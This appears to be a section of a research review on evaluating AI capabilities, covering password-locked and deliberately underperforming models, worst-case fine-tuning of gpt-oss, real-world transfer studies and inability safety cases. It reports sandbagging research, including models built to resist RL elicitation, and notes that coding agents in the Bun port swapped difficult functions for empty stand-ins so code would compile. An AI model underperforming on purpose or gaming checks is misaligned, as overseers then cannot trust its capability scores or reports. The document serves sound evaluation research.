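In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues also studied password-locked models and, according to Taylor and colleagues, also found that a few demonstrations were effective. Training a model merely to stop refusing requests brought out hidden performance in some of the earlier work, including that of Hofstätter and colleagues, but not in the joint study by Taylor and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the test.

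In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) report that models they had built to underperform successfully resisted RL intended to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research tasks. This supports Hubinger's view that failure after RL is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than failure after supervised training.

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately built in the underperformance, which may make it easier to remove than underperformance that arises on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this concern with small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models that had the password lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that received it later, but still only a small number.

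Researchers can also measure recovery only against the ability they already know how to bring out. If a model scores 60% with the password and 60% after training, they count this as full recovery, even though the model may have abilities that neither the password nor training brings out.

### OpenAI's search for a practical ceiling

In 2025, OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, and the developer can't withdraw the weights once they are out. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at potentially dangerous tasks in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

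The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own RL methods to train the model to stop refusing requests, search the web on biology questions, and solve hacking challenges with a command line.

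The researchers compared the result with OpenAI's model o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", the capability level that matters for its safety policy. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI had also found that gpt-oss-120b did not reach its indicative thresholds for High without the extra training.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It performed about as well as o3 on average in tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Most of the improvement came from web browsing and removing refusals. On one test, the released model scored zero only because it refused to answer, so the score greatly understated its ability. The trained model still fell short of human experts at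 finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created additional training data for that skill.

Training on 264 cybersecurity challenges hardly changed the model's scores. It did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 solved any of the five simulated networks without hints. Other methods, including demonstrations from a stronger model and a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps, added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. The model had already been trained extensively to work independently, so a little more training in one field made little difference.

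More attempts could still raise the success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. That many attempts could be feasible for an attacker searching public code for flaws, but much less so for one attacking a live network.

The study is a serious attempt to find a practical ceiling, and its results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. But it directly establishes only a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why someone with a similar budget might do better. Their training dataset was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original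 training data, which might have added knowledge that RL can't supply.

OpenAI asked outside experts to look for gaps in the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days with data it could obtain. People who download the model have no such deadline and can also use training methods and scaffolds developed after its release. Redwood Research doubts that a developer's testers can stand in for the entire research community.

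Even if gpt-oss is weaker than o3, that shows it is below the High level only if OpenAI was right that o3 is below that level. If OpenAI missed an ability in o3, the conclusion about gpt-oss would be weaker too.

### Revealed or newly taught

When training raises a score, the model may have had the ability all along, or the training may have taught it. Taylor and colleagues had this problem with the model that underperformed on hacking puzzles. The password raised its score by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by 36. The extra 23 points could be ability that the password didn't bring out, or something the model learned from the demonstration. Models that weren't built to underperform also improved after such training, by 10 points in two cases.

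Tic-tac-toe was the clearest case of teaching. After training on a single won game, most of the models won almost every time. Their opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win just by repeating the moves from that game, without getting any better against other opponents.

Training can teach a model a new ability or bring out a hidden one, and whether the difference matters depends on what people can do with the model. If its weights are public, an attacker can train it as well as the testers can, so both kinds of ability count. People who can only send it prompts can't use an ability that exists only after training, but a good prompt might bring out a hidden one. A score after training can therefore overstate what these users could get, and a developer who treats it as a ceiling may add unnecessary safeguards.

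Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why ordinary results don't settle the question. A hidden ability and a missing one can start from the same score, and in both cases the score can rise with training. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from the training data. The measure starts from the model's surprise at each correct answer. If the model gave that answer a probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer it thought had a one-in-four chance costs 2 bits. Their measure, the excess description length, is

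EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at the i-th training answer just before the model trains on it, n is the number of training examples, and L is the finished model's average surprise on new questions.

Suppose two models train on 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and both begin by guessing. One already has the ability and needs a single example to bring it out. Its surprise is 2 bits on the first question and almost nothing afterwards, so its EDL is about 2 bits. The other has to learn the subject, and its surprise falls evenly from 2 bits to zero over the 100 questions, so its EDL is about 100 bits. Both models go from 25% accuracy to nearly 100%, but the second absorbs about 50 times as much information. Memorising doesn't inflate the EDL. If the training answers are random, the model gets no better at new questions and the EDL stays near zero.

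Experiments suggest that bringing out a model's hidden abilities often takes very little information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can achieve up to half the improvement from fine-tuning the whole model. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, as much as about 200 characters of plain text, which seems too little to contain a new skill of any complexity. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is often enough to bring it out.

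Still, a large improvement from one example doesn't prove that the ability was already there. Teaching the winning moves in tic-tac-toe also takes very little information, and the models learned them from the demonstration. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that one example can resolve a lot of uncertainty about a task's rule. Their measure is therefore most informative for complex skills, which would take a lot of information to teach.

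It is also more useful for interpreting successes than failures. If training doesn't improve the model at all, the EDL is close to zero, whether the model lacks the ability or the testers chose their training badly.

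## How results carry over from tests to other settings

Better prompts, bigger budgets and training on the task help testers find out how well a model can do on a test. But people usually want to know what the model can do outside the test, and a lower bound from one setting doesn't automatically hold in another. A high jumper who clears 1.80 metres from a dry run-up hasn't shown that she can do it from a wet one.

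### What a proxy task assumes

If a model answers 60% of 200 randomly drawn questions correctly, its success rate on the whole collection is probably between 53% and 67%. This interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a claim about real work also requires assuming that the test is a good proxy for that work.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on that assumption. A score is a weighted average,

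score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

where wₖ is the share of tasks of kind k in the test, and rₖ is the model's success rate on that kind. Suppose that 80% of the test tasks have a clear goal and 20% have a vague one, and that the model succeeds on 70% of the clear tasks and 20% of the vague ones. Its score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. In a job where the proportions are reversed, the same model would succeed only 30% of the time. A longer test would narrow the interval around 60% but bring it no closer to 30%.

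Testers who know how often each kind of task comes up in the job can reweight their results to match, much as Wu and colleagues do for several environments at once. Reweighting doesn't help if the job includes a kind of task that the test left out, because the testers have no success rate for it. Success rates can also change when the same kind of task comes up in different surroundings.

Several things make work outside a test harder. The goal may be unclear, and there may be no automatic grader to check whether the model has finished. Some jobs require manual skill. The user may not know what to ask, and on a computer network someone may be trying to stop the model. But people outside a test may also have more time, more money and better tools than the testers had, and dozens of agents working at once. They can step in when an agent gets stuck.

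### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) used human reviewers instead of automatic tests. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it makes it part of the official version.) METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes to merge, from three of the open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests.

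That estimate already allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it.

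Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem. METR assumed the maintainers would reject every change that failed the automatic tests, which could underestimate the models because OpenAI found faulty tests in the same set. But when the maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes for 27 problems, they found a valid fix for only one problem.

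Each model in METR's study had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. We can therefore learn little from the study about the models' best performance, and METR does not claim that they are unable to write acceptable code. The study does show that a score of 60% on this benchmark doesn't mean a model can, on its own, resolve 60% of a project's issues to the maintainers' satisfaction.

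METR's data suggest that the gap between the automatic grader's scores and the maintainers' scores grew by nearly 10 points a year, because the grader's scores rose faster. If so, forecasters cannot correct for the gap by subtracting a constant. But METR considers the evidence of growth weak. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimated growth fell to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

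### Research without a grader

AI agents have already beaten experts at some research tasks with a fixed measure of success, such as training a small language model more efficiently. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also handle research in which part of the job is to work out what would count as an answer. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

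They gave one paper 2 out of 6, a "Reject", and the other 1 out of 6, a "Strong Reject". Yet the agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human helpers fixed a fault in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, but this did not happen.

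The agents failed because of poor judgement. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. They left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have fixed the papers.

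This evidence comes from two papers, and the graders were not impartial. They knew an AI had written the submissions and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders because ordinary peer review has other faults. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

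The agents' failure is also a null result, so the agents might succeed with a better scaffold. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused them, though the team plans further runs with newer models and improved scaffolds.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

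Real use can also go well beyond what a test has measured. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory themselves, and their mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The original program had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Sumner merged the translation after 11 days and puts the cost at about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

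Before having the model translate the code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how patterns in Zig should map to Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, most of them loops in which one instance of Claude did a piece of work, two others looked for faults and another made the corrections. Up to 64 instances ran at once.

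According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating Bun into Rust took about two days, after which nothing compiled. Most of the remaining time went into fixing compiler errors, about 16,000 by Sumner's count, and then failing tests.

Sumner watched the workflows throughout and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the instances interfered with one another's work through the shared version-control system, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, they got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins, and he added a stricter rule for the reviewers.

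He also had an unusually good set of tests. Bun's existing tests make over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they could be run on the Rust version without being translated. The new version passed all of them on every platform, but it still had 19 known faults that the original didn't, all since fixed. In one, a line of code that worked in the version for developers was missing from the version for users.

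Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the estimate of three engineers for a year is his own. But other people can check that the translation works. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests the new Bun is in everyday use.

Three engineers working for a year put in roughly 6,000 hours, while METR considered its time horizons unreliable above 16 hours. But nobody gave the model the whole job as one task, so the job doesn't show that the model has a time horizon of 6,000 hours. The work averages about four hours per file over 1,448 files, and the model had the old code as an exact specification for each file. Some of the work, such as untangling dependencies between parts of the program, spanned many files, but much of it consisted of pieces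 no longer than tasks in existing tests.

The port therefore supports two lower bounds. One is for the model, which can translate and repair pieces of a large program when it has a guide, reviewers and thorough tests. The other is for the whole arrangement, including the money, the parallel instances, the old code, the tests and Sumner himself, which can translate half a million lines into another language in 11 days. To learn how much the model or the engineer contributed, someone would have to repeat the work with a weaker model or without an experienced engineer, which Sumner did not do.

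One success doesn't show how often similar projects succeed, and people are more likely to write about the ones that do. An attacker could copy much of Sumner's method, since it needs only money, some skill and access to a strong model. But few attackers would have a million ready-made checks to test whether each piece of their plan worked.

### Defended networks

It is hard to predict even whether a test score overstates or understates an AI's ability to carry out computer attacks in other settings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) calls its collection of short cyber tasks "narrow". Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's conclusion that its results don't show how these abilities "will perform against defended enterprise systems".

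Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* acknowledges this limitation but notes that most real networks are full of flaws, wrong settings, unused security tools and unread alerts. It concludes that models probably won't struggle much outside the test. A real network can be harder to attack than a simulation because people are defending it, or easier because they have neglected it. An attacker may also spend more than the testers did.

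Some evidence comes from a real system. AISI staff spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of a staging version of their own research platform, a copy kept for trying out changes. They found several real problems, including a previously unknown one in the cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This result is a lower bound on what skilled staff can find when they use models on a system they run themselves. An outsider would start with less knowledge and less access.

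Test results can overstate or understate what happens in real use, so no standard correction will remove the gap. Maintainers turn down half of the code that passes its tests, but halving every score for that reason would make no sense for the Bun port, where people achieved far more than any single test had measured. Raising every score would have made the forecast for the two research papers worse.

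### When a person uses the model

In much everyday use, a person has to describe the problem to the model and then decide what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much can go wrong in these two steps in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group could use whatever they normally would.

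When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that these participants had. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

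The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly better, at 39%. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

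Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The study doesn't weaken the lower bound on what the models themselves can do, because a doctor who typed in the full description would have got a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In cases of misuse, a criminal with expert knowledge is more like that doctor, though one without it may be more like the participants.

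### Novices in a laboratory

The fear that language models could help untrained people make biological weapons rests partly on written tests. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on questions about biological knowledge, planning laboratory work and troubleshooting failed experiments. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this performance carries over to helping novices with physical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked through tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

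The main outcome was whether people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and a novice may not notice such mistakes. Some of the work also depends on things that are easier to show than to describe, such as what healthy cells look like. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. About 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, which suggests they weren't getting all the help available. But those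 who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial doesn't show that the models failed to help. People with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks as people without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

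The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 150 participants would have been enough to detect that difference. Because success was rarer than expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model's assumptions hold) from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but Hong and colleagues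 chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

A trial that finds no significant uplift is a null result, like a series of failed attempts at a test task, and the interval around its estimate determines how large an effect it can rule out. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that a tenfold improvement on a typical task is very unlikely for novices with four hours of training in using mid-2025 models, but it can't rule out a doubling, even for that group. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate because people are becoming more practised with these models, and newer biology tools make fewer errors in the sequence analysis that held their participants back.

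## Other arguments that a model lacks a capability

OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, cannot break into a company network, and people who know the model are sure of this without further tests. If failed tests can't set an upper bound, then either this certainty rests on something else, or the argument against upper bounds is flawed because it implies that we can't be sure even about GPT-2.

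People are sure that GPT-2 can't attack a computer network because of other things they know about the model, such as how badly it does on far simpler tasks. Their confidence doesn't rest on failed attempts, since hardly anyone has tried to attack a network with GPT-2, and even a thousand failures would have ruled out only the methods used. People know similar things about newer models, but this knowledge supports weaker conclusions the closer a model is to having the ability in question.

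### Failure on much easier tasks

GPT-2 can't reliably follow an instruction or write a short program that works. A 32-step attack like The Last Ones requires doing both many times, so GPT-2's failure on these simple tasks is evidence that it can't complete the attack.

Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and it cannot retry. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is p³², which is about one in four billion at p = 50%, 3.4% at 90%, and 38% at 97%. A slightly better prompt might raise a model from 90% to 97% per step and make the attack eleven times as likely to succeed. A model at 50% would need a large improvement at almost every step. Real agents can retry, so they do better than this, but a model at 50% still needs a much larger improvement than one at 90%.

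Failure on an easy task is still a null result, so a better method might reverse it. But easy tasks are quick to repeat thousands of times, and the largest known improvements from better methods were in models that already had the basic skills. For example, Naptime greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results but barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart write that this argument works only if success on the easier task is necessary for success on the dangerous one. For example, an attacker who can't write code to exploit a software flaw might still get in with a stolen password. Testers who know the usual routes as well as criminals do may be able to show that every route requires the skill being tested. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show this for an AI system acting on its own.

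A model may also learn a missing skill from the text in its context while it works, which Barnett and Thiergart call a further obstacle to upper bounds. If a model has some of the component skills of a dangerous task, testers can't easily predict whether it could learn the rest this way. A model that narrowly fails every component test might look safe and still reach the required level by learning from its context. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, less than two pages, so a manual on network security would not fit. A current model can read the whole manual and try out the commands.

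The argument applies only to the model that failed. Developers would like to extend it to future models by watching for precursor capabilities, simpler skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write code with an elaborate hidden back door. But they know of no good general method for establishing which skills will come first, and one underlying improvement could produce both the precursor and the dangerous ability at once.

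### Position on a trend

GPT-2 is also much less capable than recent models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a study by the safety organisation Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons on offensive cybersecurity tasks. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months if the fit includes only models released since 2024. Two models from early 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. They had a budget of two million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

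Extrapolating back seven years from 3.2 hours, at 9.8 months per doubling, gives a horizon of about half a minute for a model of early 2019. The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours, which is 2,400 times as long, or more than eleven doublings. A better test could hardly raise the estimate that much. When AISI raised the token budget for frontier models twentyfold, its estimate of their horizon rose from two hours to 14, or just under three doublings.

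A time horizon describes typical performance, but an attacker may need only one success, so a horizon is a poor upper bound on capability. If METR's curve had the shallow slope found for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a half-minute horizon would have about a 1% chance of completing a 20-hour task. Nobody believes GPT-2 has such a chance, so people's certainty that it can't complete the task must come from something other than the curve.

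The same problem arose with a much stronger model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which AISI and its American counterpart assessed in July 2026. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it would have been wrong to conclude from its average that it couldn't finish.

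Trends are even less reliable for predicting what the next model won't be able to do. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. In February its estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond even that trend. At the November rate, the horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the February rate, 5.9-fold. A developer who used the November figure to argue that next year's model would stay below some threshold would have allowed for less than half the growth implied by the February figure. AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a law.

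Some abilities have appeared with no visible trend before them. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers built a simple agent in 91 lines of code and had it attack known software flaws using their public descriptions. The agent exploited 87% of the flaws with GPT-4 and none with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open-source models. Extrapolating from the weaker models' results would have given a prediction of zero for GPT-4.

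Such a jump can come from gradual progress if a task has many steps. If a model improves from 50% to 98% on each step of a ten-step task, its chance of finishing rises from 0.1% to 82%. Testers who score each step would notice the improvement before the jump, as long as they know what the steps are.

### Knowledge kept out of training

Developers can also try to keep a model ignorant of dangerous subjects by removing them from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. They then tested the models with questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A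 model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right by picking the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess and ran another version that didn't show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general abilities showed no decline.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which took 17 hours on two processors. The models still showed substantial resistance to learning it. Methods for removing knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one such method, circuit breaking, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

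O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering therefore limits what a model remembers but not what it can do with text that it is given or finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models worse at using such text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

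O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous information may not need the model. This is a good argument if the person wants a single fact. It is weaker if the person must combine hundreds of papers into a plan, because a model could save a novice much of that effort.

Resistance to fine-tuning also depends on how researchers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents from the training data of a model with about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the model could predict the text of medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Predicting text is an easier test than answering specialist questions, because a model can improve at it by picking up vocabulary and style. This may explain part of the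 difference from the earlier result.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a stronger method that repeatedly trained the model to do worse on medical text. This raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens, over 20 times as many, but still only 0.01% as much text as in the original training. Every method they tested eventually failed by this measure.

Filtering training data may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one 30th. Both effects grew with model size. The 7,000-fold handicap is severe, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the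 model's medical ability, because more training on medical text would still reduce it.

Finding everything that needs removing is also hard. In an early example, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recount that people could still get some basic French out of it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes reliable labelling of harmful text at scale as a critical problem for the approach.

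For a safety argument, filtering is most useful against people who don't have the removed data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data, and the collection they used for questions and fine-tuning was part of a project that cost over $200,000. Their evidence for a ceiling also includes failed attacks, and they acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

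O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It is less suited to the ability to attack computers, because much of the knowledge needed is ordinary programming knowledge, and removing that would take away one of the main reasons people use these models.

### Limits of the network itself

Some limits are mathematical, and no prompt can remove them. The largest version of GPT-2 passes each token through 48 layers in order, so it can do only a fixed number of successive calculations before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more successive steps than that, the model can't solve it in a single token. Writing out intermediate reasoning loosens the limit, because every new token allows another pass through the layers. A scaffold can similarly loosen the limit on how much a model can read by giving it back its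 own notes.

Other limits hold even with reasoning and a scaffold. Suppose a model has to guess a 128-bit encryption key and learns only whether each guess is right. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A model with a trillion weights, all of them in use, does roughly two trillion operations per token, or 2 × 10²⁰ operations over a budget of 100 million tokens. Even at one operation per guess, it could try fewer than one key in 10¹⁸. Access to other computers wouldn't help, because no existing computer could search that many keys either.

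This is a true upper bound, and it doesn't depend on the testers' skill. But it is as loose as the physiologists' four-metre limit for the high jumper. Attackers usually steal encryption keys or find a server that somebody forgot to update, rather than guessing the keys. A safety decision requires a limit on those easier methods, and mathematics provides none, since people use them all the time with far less computation.

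### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

A developer worried about misuse can avoid these difficulties by asking only what particular attackers could get from the model. It can hire a team that is better than those attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities. If the team fails, the attackers should fail too.

Clymer, in an analysis for Redwood Research, calls this "human-bounding elicitation". In his example, the team is 100 full-time contractors. They probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and each is probably more skilled. The argument for an upper bound then rests on comparing the two groups' labour and skills, which is much easier than establishing everything a model could do.

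Barnett and Thiergart want testers to have better access to a model than attackers have, and to find every way of causing harm that attackers could find. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state. This may matter less for weaker models, because a state with expert hackers might find it easier to rely on those hackers than to get good work out of a mediocre model. That reason no longer applies once a model exceeds human ability, or lets a state automate attacks on a scale its staff could not manage.

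Clymer's comparison applies only while the model and the methods for using it stay the same. Publishing the weights breaks this condition, because thousands of people then start looking for better methods, and no team of testers can represent them all. Suppose each of 100 testers has a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a method that works, which gives the team about a 2% chance. If 100,000 members of the public search independently, each with a tenth of a tester's chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%. Once someone publishes the method, even the least skilled attacker can use it.

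The testers can read that publication too. Clymer therefore suggests that developers repeat their tests as methods improve and respond if the results become dangerous. This works as long as the model runs only on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it. The developer can't restrict weights that people have already downloaded or stolen. The original result might still hold for a thief with little money or skill, but the developer usually won't know who has a copy.

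An upper bound on one closed model's capabilities also becomes less useful when similar open models appear. Import AI reports that Lyptus Research estimated GLM-5, the best recent open model in its study, to be only 5.7 months behind the leading closed models in offensive cybersecurity.

### Inability safety cases

Developers can combine these grounds in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases date back to 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally introduced them, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In an inability safety case, the developer argues that a system is safe because it couldn't cause serious harm even without safeguards.

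*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what such an argument could look like for cyberattacks. It begins with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer can't test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so it has to watch for novel attacks after release and have a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

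For conventional attacks, the developer specifies each risk by naming an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a person without technical expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". To do this, the developer chooses sets of hacking puzzles as proxy tasks and measures how well non-experts and apprentices do on them without the model. It then tests the model, alone and with human help, and argues that the testers brought out enough of the model's ability.

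This template reuses several of the earlier grounds. Developers should test at least the easiest ways of causing harm, because a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. Testers need to put less effort into elicitation to rule out misuse by an amateur than by a state. A smooth scaling trend is some evidence against the sudden jump in ability that a model might need in order to hide its skills during fine-tuning.

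Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", ways the argument could fail. For example, a company under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. A state might have a private collection of software flaws that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the testers'. Setting the threshold for concern well below the dangerous level gives some protection against better data and undisclosed methods.

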